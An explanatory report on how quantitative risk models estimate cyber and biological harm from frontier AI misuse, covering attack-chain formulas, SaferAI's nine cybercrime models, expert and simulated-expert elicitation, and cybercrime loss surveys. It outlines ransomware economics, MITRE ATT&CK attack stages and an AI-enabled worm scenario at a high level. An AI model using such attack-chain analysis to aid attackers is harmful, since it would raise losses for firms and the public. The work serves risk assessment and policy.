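# How Precisely Quantitative Risk Models Can Estimate Cyber and Biological Harm from Frontier AI

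## What the models estimate and what it takes to resolve one in ten thousand per year

A quantitative risk model estimates the probability and size of a defined harm. Nuclear and aerospace engineers developed the practice in the mid-twentieth century. Since 2024, nonprofits, forecasting groups, AI developers and government institutes have applied it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Much of their work concerns misuse, such as a criminal gang using a language model to break into company networks or a terrorist using one for help with a pathogen. Some of the results are annual probabilities, meaning the chance that a defined event happens at least once in a given year. Others are estimates of expected annual harm, meaning the probability-weighted average of deaths or money lost per year.

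How such estimates can be used depends on their precision. A regulator who wants to keep a risk below one in ten thousand per year (0.01%) needs an estimate precise enough to show whether the risk is above or below that limit. Models are needed because experience alone can't provide that estimate. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 years without an event to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit.

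### From a scenario to a number

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, divides risk modeling into two parts. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard, such as an AI system that can write working malware, to a harm, such as a company's losses. Risk estimation then assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps.

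The arithmetic is multiplication. In a companion study from the same group, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply how often someone starts the sequence, the probability that the whole sequence succeeds, and the harm if it does. For misuse they split the frequency again, into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, because AI could tempt more people to try and could also let each of them work faster. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected annual harm from one attack pathway as

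E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the yearly number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm per success. They work this out twice, once with AI assistance and once for the baseline (the risk without it), and add up the differences across pathways. The difference comes from uplift, the increase that AI gives to attackers' success, numbers or reach.

As an invented example, suppose there are five attempts a year at some attack. Each attempt must pass four stages, with probabilities of 10%, 10%, 5% and 4%, each given success at the stage before. An attempt then has a 1 in 50,000 chance of succeeding, and with five attempts a year, the annual probability of a success is 1 in 10,000. (Strictly, for an expected frequency λ the annual probability is 1 − e^−λ, but at this size the two are practically equal.) If a success would kill 100,000 people, the expected annual harm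 is ten deaths.

Murray and colleagues use six steps to put numbers into the formula. They choose representative scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, which in their cyber example gives 560 combinations to narrow down. They break each scenario into parameters, then set the baseline from historical rates and case studies. Next they pick indicators of AI capability, mostly benchmark scores, and ask experts how each parameter would change if an AI system could do every benchmark task up to a given difficulty. Finally, they run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values for each uncertain parameter to produce a distribution for the total.

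### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

This work addresses a gap in how developers manage risk. Their published safety frameworks rely mostly on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. As Touzet and colleagues put it, a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. The score doesn't measure how many people would misuse the system, which targets they would choose, or how well those targets could defend themselves.

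The idea of limiting the risk itself goes back to a 2024 proposal by Koessler and colleagues. According to Anterola and colleagues, Koessler's group recommended expressing misuse limits as expected harm. But because of doubts about the reliability of risk estimates, the group wanted them to inform where capability thresholds are set, not to decide releases directly. Capability thresholds are easier to check, though less principled than risk thresholds.

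That caution still looks right two years later. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to model risks using "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reported no consensus on which methods qualify. Developers have not supplied their own numbers either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance. It criticized the framework for leaving terms such as "severe harm" undefined and recommended stating the maximum acceptable risk as a probability and a severity.

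### Where one in ten thousand comes from

The figure of 1 in 10,000 per year comes from outside AI, and its sources do not all apply it to the same thing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI's capability thresholds with the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. The broader British rule is in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 policy statement by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace safety regulator. It sets 1 in 10,000 per year as the highest risk of death that any member of the public should bear when others impose the risk "in the wider interest of society".

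That limit applies to one person's chance of dying, not to the chance of a catastrophe. If everyone in a country of 60 million bore a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, about 6,000 people would die every year. HSE has a separate criterion for accidents with many victims. It treats an event that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE based that level on the risk from a cluster of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements, and it warns against applying the criterion to very different hazards. Applying it anyway, and lowering the tolerable frequency in proportion to the number of deaths, would give a limit of 1 in 10 million per year for an event that kills 100,000 people.

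A second way to arrive at the figure is to start from natural risk. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) conclude from the at least 200,000 years *Homo sapiens* has existed that the annual probability of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. (At 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have less than one chance in a million of lasting that long.) An artificial extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would therefore almost certainly exceed the total natural risk. A smaller artificial risk would not necessarily be acceptable. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* disputes the view that an artificial risk is tolerable if natural risks exceed it, using the example of an industry that kills 10,000 people a year without consulting them. Few people would excuse that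 industry on the grounds that the deaths barely change overall mortality rates.

For AI, then, one in ten thousand works better as a test of precision than as a settled limit.

### A probability needs a harm level

The most widely cited legal definition of catastrophic risk contains no probability. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines it as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the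 same form and harm from lawful activity of the federal government.

Two features of this wording complicate comparison with a model's output. A gang that directs an AI system through a ransomware attack exercises human oversight, so the cyberattack clause seems to exclude the cases that most cyber models cover. The threshold also applies to single incidents. A thousand thefts of $1 million each amount to $1 billion a year in expected harm, but each theft falls far below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch when they use $1 billion as a benchmark for annual totals.

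Biological forecasts use far higher levels of harm. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the XPT, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill 10% of humanity by 2100, and the chance that one would cause extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the medians for the 10% level as 0.8% among superforecasters and 3% among biorisk experts. Spread evenly over 78 years, these medians come to about 0.01% and 0.04% a year. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023)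 makes a similar conversion for extinction, but with all of the risk falling after such pathogens become feasible.

| Harm level | Annual probability | Compared with 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property loss, in one incident (State of California) | None in the law | – |
| Human-caused epidemic, more than 100,000 deaths (Forecasting Research Institute) | 0.3% (median expert) | 30 times higher |
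| Engineered pathogen kills 10% of humanity (XPT) | 0.01% (superforecasters); 0.04% (biorisk experts) | Equal; 4 times higher |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction (XPT) | 0.00016% (superforecasters); 0.023% (domain experts) | About 60 times lower; twice as high |

The rows come from different questions and different people, so they do not form a curve. But they show that nobody can say whether the risk is above one in ten thousand without specifying the harm. In the same tournament, superforecasters' estimates are at the limit for one level of harm and far below it for the next.

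The 0.3% in the 100,000-death row is a baseline, and the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% under several hypothetical AI capabilities. If the baseline alone is thirty times the limit of one in ten thousand, no AI developer can bring the total below that limit. The limit could then apply only to the uplift, here 1.2 percentage points, which is the difference between two uncertain numbers.

### Three things called uncertainty

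Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. These answers give an interval for that one expert. A 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the expert's own probability distribution.

Forecasting studies often report disagreement between people instead of each person's own uncertainty. Every member of a group can be quite sure of an answer while the group's answers span two orders of magnitude. In the XPT, the medians of superforecasters and biorisk experts differed by that much on extinction from engineered pathogens. The result can depend on how an analyst combines such answers. If one expert says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 100,000, the arithmetic average is about 1 in 2,000 and the geometric average is 1 in 10,000. Murray and colleagues avoid choosing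 an average by drawing all the parameters for each simulation run from a single expert, picked at random. The final distribution therefore includes both the experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them, and an expert who is pessimistic about every step stays pessimistic throughout a run.

Neither kind of interval covers error in the model itself. Touzet and colleagues distinguish estimation error, which more data can reduce, from approximation error, the gap between the real process and the simplified model of it, which more data will not reduce. Modelers usually add a "leak" term to account for paths to harm that the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they may have missed some paths. They add that their intervals describe uncertainty about average values, so the method probably understates the total where rare,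 enormous losses dominate.

This is the most damaging of the three for small probabilities. Suppose a model's result is 1 in 100,000, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that its builders overlooked a path with a risk of 1 in 50. That possibility adds 2 in 10,000 to the overall risk, which is twenty times the model's result. Estimating the model's existing parameters more carefully would not reveal the omission.

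### The interval ratio and the margin rule

Intervals on small probabilities are easiest to compare by their interval ratio, which is the top of the interval divided by the bottom, so a range from 0.001% to 0.1% has a ratio of 100. Ratios are comparable only between intervals of the same kind, and many studies give an interquartile range, which covers only the middle half of the values. Products of many uncertain factors often follow a lognormal distribution, one whose logarithm follows the bell curve. On a log scale, its 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre and its interquartile range extends 0.674, so the 90% interval is about 2.4 times as wide. An interquartile range with a ratio of 10 therefore corresponds to a 90% interval with a ratio of about 275. The conversion holds only within a single distribution, so it cannot convert the spread of many people's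 best guesses into any one person's uncertainty.

Resolving a probability means showing, with stated confidence, that it lies on one side of a limit. If a 90% interval is symmetric on a log scale, its top equals the median times the square root of the ratio of its top to its bottom. When that ratio is 100, the top is ten times the median, so the median must be below 1 in 100,000 for the 95th percentile to fall below 1 in 10,000. Showing that the probability is above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence requires a median above 1 in 1,000.

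| Interval ratio | Central estimate that shows a risk below 1 in 10,000 | Central estimate that shows a risk above it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | under 1 in 20,000 | over 1 in 5,000 |
| 10 | under 1 in 32,000 | over 1 in 3,200 |
| 100 | under 1 in 100,000 | over 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | under 1 in 320,000 | over 1 in 320 |
| 10,000 | under 1 in 1,000,000 | over 1 in 100 |

An interval centred on 1 in 10,000 excludes risks ten times larger and ten times smaller only if the ratio of its upper to lower bound is less than 100. Wider intervals also raise the mean relative to the median, which matters because expected harm depends on the mean. In a lognormal distribution, the mean is 2.7 times the median when the ratio is 100 and about 50 times the median when it is 10,000.

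How quickly a model reaches such ratios depends on whether its errors share a cause. In the invented attack with five attempts and four stages, suppose each of the five numbers has a 90% interval from half to double its value, which would be unusually precise for this field. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result has an interval ratio of about 22. If they all run in the same direction, because one misjudgement about AI assistance affects every stage, the ratio is 1,024. A central estimate of 1 in 50,000 would show that the risk is below the limit in the first case but not in the second. Murray and colleagues capture some of this dependence by drawing one expert at a time, but they leave out the likelihood that more attackers will try as success becomes easier.

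## Attack-chain simulations of AI-enabled cybercrime

SaferAI tried its six-step method on cybercrime first. Criminals already use AI systems, attacks happen every day, and most of the harm has a price, so modelers have more to work with than they do for bioterrorism. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models. Each estimates the expected annual loss in US dollars from one type of attack, first without AI and then at several levels of AI capability. (The methodology paper cites this study in advance as "Barrett et al.", but the published title page lists Murray first.)

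### Nine scenarios and four factors

The attackers in the nine scenarios come from a five-level scale that the research institute RAND published in 2024. The scale runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Murray and colleagues favored combinations of attacker, target and method with a historical record. They dropped unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and those where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. Four cybersecurity experts helped them refine the list.

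| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Invoice fraud through phishing |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Data-rich organizations, such as clinics and law firms | Data theft and extortion |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Small and medium-sized firms | Theft of logins for resale |
| Gang of about ten with up to $1 million | Banks, retailers, telecom companies | Flooding a service with traffic |
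| Gang of about ten with about $1 million | Firms with $10–50 million in revenue | Ransomware |
| Gang of about ten with about $1 million | Firms with $250 million–1 billion in revenue | Ransomware |
| Leading state cyber unit | Regional electric utility | Sabotage |
| Leading state cyber unit | Large multi-state electric utility | Sabotage |
| Top-priority state cyber unit | Defense contractor | Espionage |

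Every model multiplies four factors:

L = A × F × P × D

Here L is the expected annual loss, A the number of attackers, F the attempts each makes per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and D the damage per success. P is itself a product of the steps in the attack:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog that sorts attackers' behavior into 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to others. A tactic counts as a step only if failing at it would end the attack. Each p is the probability of success at that step, given success at the step before. If either of two techniques would be enough, with success probabilities a and b, the model combines them as a + b − ab.

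This structure leaves out partial success, because every step either succeeds or fails. A tactic that an attacker has to repeat several times during one break-in gets a single probability, so the expert has to combine the attempts mentally. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues argue that narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with benchmarks, but they concede that spelling out one path means missing others that an expert judging the outcome as a whole might have considered.

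### A worked example without AI

One input to the model of ransomware against small businesses is the number of attackers, which are gangs of about ten people who rent ransomware from larger criminal operators. Murray and colleagues start with an estimated 700 customers of such operators and take about 200 of them to be gangs of this size. They assume that 40% of these gangs target small businesses, that 40% of those both encrypt and steal data, and that 29% of the gangs that do both get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs.

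They found no usable record of how often such gangs try. One estimate, from the gangs' working time, gave 150 attempts a year; a second, from counts of successful attacks, gave 350; a third, from the income a gang needs to keep going, gave 400. They settled on 200. For the probability of success they multiplied nine uncertain steps:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

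The damage per success is about $0.8 million, which consists of $650,000 in recovery costs and an average ransom of $165,000 (a 30% chance that the victim pays $550,000). The baseline is then

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled up the gangs' implied ransom income to the whole ransomware industry. They got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million in payments that Chainalysis counted for 2024. The match is encouraging, but it covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the modeled loss. It also tests only the product of the model's factors, so half as many attempts with twice the success rate would match equally well. The estimates of 350 and 400 attempts already assume a success rate of about 10%, so an error in that rate would carry over into the number of attempts.

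Each input has a 90% interval. The number of gangs ranges from 1 to 40, attempts per gang from 75 to 500, and recovery costs from $300,000 to $1.5 million. If all the errors were independent and roughly lognormal, the upper end of the interval around the $102 million estimate, which does not yet include any effect of AI, would be about 160 times the lower end.

### From a benchmark score to a success rate

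To add AI to their model, Murray and colleagues needed a measure of capability that they could connect to each factor. They reviewed 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two, rejecting most of the others because they used multiple-choice questions or a language model as the judge. Cybench contains 40 hacking-competition puzzles, ranked by the fastest human team's solving time. BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It has no reliable difficulty ranking, so the modelers had a language model rank the tasks in four ways and merged the results.

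The small-business model uses BountyBench to inform its estimates of the number of gangs, their attempts and the early steps of the attack, and Cybench for the later steps and the damage. Some of these pairings are weak. Murray and colleagues note that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark, and many of their experts found it hard to draw conclusions about ransom negotiations from hacking puzzles.

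The experts had to imagine an AI system that could reliably solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. According to the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues, such a system solves that task and every easier one more than 90% of the time, and usually fails at harder ones.

Real systems don't solve every task up to a certain difficulty and fail all the harder ones. When Murray and colleagues ran their simulations, the best BountyBench result they knew of in the hardest mode, where the system has to find the flaw itself, was five tasks out of 47. Those tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, counting from the easiest. The ranks add up to 113, and since the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, the procedure treats the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, even though it solved only two of those 14 and three harder ones. The simulation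 also treats this conversion as certain, so the final interval doesn't include any uncertainty about it.

The models also assume that attackers get around all of the AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't respond with new defenses. Both assumptions raise the estimates. The study's date lowers them, because "current" AI in these models means the AI of October 2025, and newer systems are much more capable.

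### Nine experts and five personas

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability and gave a rationale for each of the 50 sets of answers. The experts then discussed their differences in a workshop run by superforecasters and answered again. Because this process takes weeks or months, the human experts covered only the small-business ransomware model. They also skipped every step in that model with a baseline probability of 85% or more.

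Some experts judged their own uncertainty better than others. Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their guesses were further from the group average, as one would hope. The correlation was 0.8 for the best expert and 0.08 for the worst, with an average of 0.38. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower.

In the other eight models, the estimates of AI's effect come from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five experts, including a network defender, a malware analyst and a former member of the intelligence community. Each prompt describes the persona's experience and bias. The network defender, for instance, makes "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities". The modelers therefore wrote some of the disagreement among the simulated experts into the prompts. They used a single round because a second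 one didn't noticeably improve the answers, and had one human expert check all the results for implausible values.

Both human and simulated experts estimated the small-business model. The simulated experts' probabilities for individual steps were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase due to AI could be more than ten times larger. The human estimate was higher even though it used an easier Cybench task to represent current AI (11th of 42 in difficulty, compared with 19th in the simulated version). Murray and colleagues accept that the simulated totals may be systematically too low.

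The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. This seems more likely to reflect personas that are too similar than real consensus, since the same language model produced all five sets of answers. The simulated experts' answers were also less consistent than the humans' because, for some factors, they expected less help from an AI system that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only an easier task.

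### From estimates to a distribution

A fitting program turns each expert's answers into a curve. For probabilities it uses a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean in either direction. For quantities it uses a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b. If m is the most likely value, the mean is

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The program chooses a and b to match the range the expert gave. The simulation then draws from these curves, one expert at a time. Murray and colleagues ran the simulation 100,000 times to produce the published table of results.

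The mean of a PERT distribution depends heavily on its maximum. With a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 100, the mean is 23.5. Lowering only the maximum to 40 reduces the mean to 13.5.

The AI of 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. It lowered the expected loss in the other two, ransomware against large firms and state espionage. The simulated experts said this was because current AI tools would hinder highly skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts had also replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetric ones, which by itself lowers the mean. At least some of the apparent fall in risk therefore comes from the changed shape of the ranges.

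### How wide the results are

Murray and colleagues give 5th and 95th percentiles for the simulated experts' version of the small-business model. The table below lists them next to the baseline inputs, with the interval ratio in brackets.

| Small-business ransomware | Baseline | AI of October 2025 | AI that masters both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1–40 (40) | 3.7–58 (16) | 5.1–64 (12) |
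| Attempts per gang per year | 75–500 (7) | 71–588 (8) | 72–712 (10) |
| Probability of success | – | 0.4%–15% (34) | 1.3%–18% (13) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.3m–1.5m (5) | $0.28m–1.8m (7) | $0.38m–1.5m (4) |
| Expected annual loss | – | $8.8m–1.75bn (199) | $30m–2.9bn (96) |

With the AI of October 2025, the expected annual loss from ransomware alone is estimated to be between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, a ratio of 199. With an interval that wide, the 95th percentile is about 14 times the midpoint on a log scale, so a regulator who wanted to show that the loss was below $1 billion would need a midpoint under about $70 million. The midpoint here is $124 million. Ransomware should be one of the easier crimes to estimate, because it is common and there is a fair amount of data on it.

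Even the ratio of 199 depends on the errors being largely independent. Treating the four factors in the table as independent and lognormal gives a ratio of about 200 for their product, almost exactly the simulation's result. The simulation draws one expert at a time to preserve the links between that expert's answers, but this makes little difference when the experts are so alike. If all four errors were in the same direction, the ratio would be about 29,000. The true ratio is presumably between 200 and 29,000.

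In a sensitivity analysis, Murray and colleagues found that no single factor explains the spread in any of the nine models, so better data on one factor would not eliminate it. The table shows that for small-business ransomware, even if the probability of success were known exactly, the other factors would still give a ratio of about 50.

The human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and only their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One possible reason is that a probability can't exceed 1, and most steps start at 50% or more. Despite the closer agreement on individual steps, multiplying their probabilities together gives an overall probability of success with a wider interval ratio than any of the quantities in the table.

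In nearly all of the nine models, the distribution of the expected loss spreads out as AI capability rises. The losses are measured in dollars, and when all the possible losses grow, the gaps between them grow too. Relative to its size, the simulated experts' estimate for small-business ransomware becomes more precise, with the ratio falling from 199 to 96. The distribution of the human experts' estimates instead developed a heavier tail at higher capability levels, even after Murray and colleagues rescaled it to remove the effect of size. The human experts' pattern is more believable, since nobody had yet seen what criminals would do with such capable systems.

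The estimates of the number of gangs are another sign of overconfidence in the simulated answers. Their interval ratio drops from 40 without AI to 16 with AI, but the effect of AI is an additional unknown and should not make the number of gangs easier to estimate. Using the ratio of 40 instead of 16 would raise the ratio for the total from 199 to about 350.

For the human experts, Murray and colleagues chart the increase in total loss with a bar for the mean and an error bar for the interquartile range. The mean lies above the top of the error bar, so a reader who took the error bar for the plausible range would exclude the mean. In a lognormal distribution, the mean exceeds the upper quartile only if the top of the 90% interval is more than about 85 times the bottom. Since the human experts were less certain than the simulated ones, their ratio is probably above 199. The error bars also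 omit uncertainty about the baseline, because the chart divides every result by a single baseline mean.

### Rare catastrophes

These models estimate an expected annual loss, which doesn't show how losses are distributed over time. The estimate would be $100 million a year whether that amount was lost every year or there was a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe and no other losses.

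The spread of the results does not fill this gap, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about averages. The 5% of simulation runs above $1.75 billion represent a 5% chance that the long-run average loss is that high, not a 5% chance of losing that much in any one year.

The distinction hardly matters for small-business ransomware, because the baseline implies more than a hundred successful attacks a year, each costing under $1 million. It matters much more for sabotage of a large utility, where the scenario is a single attack that cuts off about a million customers, so an annual probability would be more informative than an average. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, and they suggest modeling extreme losses separately in future.

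Estimating the probability of extreme costs would require different distributions. Murray and colleagues chose bounded ones partly to rule out impossible values, but a fixed maximum also rules out possible values far above the expert's range. For example, the baseline recovery cost has a most likely value of $650,000 and a 90% interval from $300,000 to $1.5 million. A PERT distribution that matches these numbers has a maximum of about $2.2 million, so it gives zero probability to a cost above $15 million, ten times the top of the interval. A lognormal distribution with the same 90% interval gives a probability of about 1 in 10 billion. If the probability of exceeding a given cost were instead inversely proportional to the square of that cost beyond the 95th percentile, as it can be in fat-tailed data, the probability of exceeding $15 million would be 1 in 2,000.

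All three curves fit the same interval, and no one can tell from the experts' answers which tail is right. The choice of curve, made before the simulation runs, has little effect on the estimate for a typical loss but largely determines the estimate for a rare one.

The method is also harder to apply to attacks that nobody has carried out yet. Their baseline number of attackers is zero, so AI's effect can't be estimated as a multiple of it, and someone has to propose an absolute number with no history to start from. Murray and colleagues say that entirely novel attacks would need a different approach.

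### Numbers for locating disagreement

Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative rather than as forecasts, and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the models can help with relative questions, such as which risks to tackle first. Even that is optimistic for now, since two of the nine scenarios came out with the wrong sign, at least partly because of how the simulated experts drew their ranges.

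Their main argument for publishing the numbers anyway is that explicit estimates let experts pinpoint where they disagree. The workshop offers some support for this. When the experts compared their figures for the number of gangs, some argued that the hardest barrier to entering the ransomware business isn't technical, because operators want deposits and victims respond to a known name, and AI supplies neither. Others expected newcomers to work without an operator, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. This disagreement might never have come up if the experts had only had to say whether AI would help criminals "significantly". Researchers could investigate it, for instance by tracking how many new gangs work without an operator.

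Explicit numbers are also easier to review. In a test described in the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. The test had only one reviewer and three altered numbers, so it shows that review can catch errors, but not how small an error it would catch.

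Murray and colleagues also hope to learn from actual losses. They argue that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, its builders can find out why. But an interval from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion is compatible with almost any loss investigators are likely to record for this type of crime.

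## Damage statistics and surveys used to estimate cyber losses

Checking a model of cyber losses requires a measurement of actual losses. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) gives the most careful recent estimate for cybercrime as a whole, about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It was produced for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit, as a baseline for judging how much AI adds. The top of the interval is 10 times the bottom, which is far narrower than the ratio of 199 for small-business ransomware. But the estimate covers harm that has already happened, so none of its uncertainty comes from forecasting.

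### Why a measured total is uncertain tenfold

Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates of cyber losses, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, partly because definitions differ. Lukosiute and colleagues count money stolen or extorted, the cost of responding to incidents and spending on prevention, for both online fraud and hacking, but leave out lost business, stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) includes several of these in its figure of $10.5 trillion for 2025, reached by "compounding upward" from $3 trillion in 2015. Three models that RAND published in 2018 gave totals from $799 billion to $22.5 trillion. Two of them add up what attackers could destroy, whether or not anyone attacks, and the third applies the losses from about 900 unusually costly incidents to whole industries.

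Crime reports record actual losses, but most victims never file one. The FBI's complaint center recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024. If victims report 10% of cybercrime, as a former head of the center suggested, and losses elsewhere are proportional to GDP, the world total is about $630 billion. If they report 90%, it is about $70 billion. Uncertainty about the reporting rate alone therefore produces a ninefold range. The gap is even larger for scams. *'What a fool I was'* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) compares $15.9 billion in reported losses with estimates of more than $500 billion a year.

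Surveys of random samples also reach victims who told nobody, so Lukosiute and colleagues calculated their total from two victim surveys and a figure for security spending.

| Part of the total | Data | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business losses and response costs | Share of UK firms harmed and average cost of their worst incident (2025 government survey of 2,180 firms) | All incidents cost 3 times as much as the worst one; public bodies add 80%; the world total is 32 times the UK's | About $200 billion |
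| Individuals' losses | Average loss from six types of crime (2020 survey of about 10,000 US adults) | The six types make up 30% of the total; the world total is 3.8 times that of the US | About $200 billion |
| Prevention | Three market-research figures for security spending, from $155 billion to $244 billion | Half of the spending goes on prevention | About $100 billion |

The estimate depends more on its assumptions than on the survey data. The UK survey asked firms only about their most disruptive incident of the year, although firms that noticed any attacks had about 20 on average. The true annual cost is therefore between one and 20 times the cost of the worst incident. Lukosiute and colleagues used a multiplier of three, arguing that a few bad incidents probably account for most of the damage. The business total would be about $60 billion with a multiplier of one and $1.2 trillion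 with a multiplier of 20, and the higher figure is above the top of their interval for all cybercrime.

The estimate for individuals has a similar weakness. Lukosiute and colleagues assume that the six crimes in the survey account for 30% of losses, but they also list a figure of 14% for 2024, because investment fraud and other types outside the survey have grown. Using 14% would raise individuals' losses from $207 billion to about $440 billion. The average loss in the survey also depends on a small number of victims. More than three quarters of it comes from bank and card fraud, and only about 1% of respondents, or roughly 110 people, had lost money that way. In the UK survey, fewer than 80 of the firms that gave costs had 250 or more employees. Since a few British firms employ over 100,000 people, the average could depend heavily on whether one of them was in the sample.

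Lukosiute and colleagues set the interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion by judgment rather than calculation. It leaves more room below the central estimate (a factor of five) than above it (a factor of two). It seems that the larger margin should be above the estimate, because the 14% coverage and any multiplier above three would both raise the total. The US standards agency NIST has a high estimate of $770 billion for American industry alone.

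Two reasonable methods of estimating scam revenue can give ranges that don't overlap. Criminal gangs in Southeast Asia hold hundreds of thousands of people in compounds and force them to run online scams. Multiplying the number of workers by their reported monthly quotas gives revenues of $111 billion to $300 billion a year. Using the ransoms that gangs demand for releasing workers as a measure of what each one earns them gives $0.7 billion to $35 billion.

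### Detecting the effect of AI

If cybercrime causes $500 billion in losses a year, AI would add $100 billion a year by increasing it by only 20%, and $1 billion, the amount in California's law, by increasing it by 0.2%. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too poor to show such increases directly.

Repeating the same survey every year would help somewhat, because a wrong multiplier cancels out when one year is compared with the next. But the mix of crimes also changes, as the fall in coverage from 30% to 14% in five years shows. A rise in losses alone also wouldn't show that AI had caused it. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for more specific signs, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in how many people fraud operations employ, and having a standing panel of experts interpret them.

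Any estimate of added harm in dollars includes the baseline's uncertainty. If the interval for the percentage increase due to AI also had an upper bound 10 times its lower bound, and the two errors were independent and lognormal, the upper bound for the added harm would be about 26 times the lower bound.

### A survey about computer worms

Annual totals are of little use for estimating the damage from a single catastrophe. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, studied one kind of catastrophe, worms that destroy or encrypt data. A worm is a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer on its own. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the two best-known examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, which both struck in 2017, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively. They think slightly different versions could have caused around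 $100 billion. Other types of catastrophe have no such precedent. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, a catastrophic attack on the US power grid would have to be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

Halstead and Righetti write that would-be attackers face one main obstacle, finding and exploiting a flaw that lets a worm take over widely used software without any action by the victim. In their scenario, which removes much of this obstacle, a study finds that frontier AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop such an exploit in three months. The scenario assumes by default that the AI has no safeguards and that its weights are free to download.

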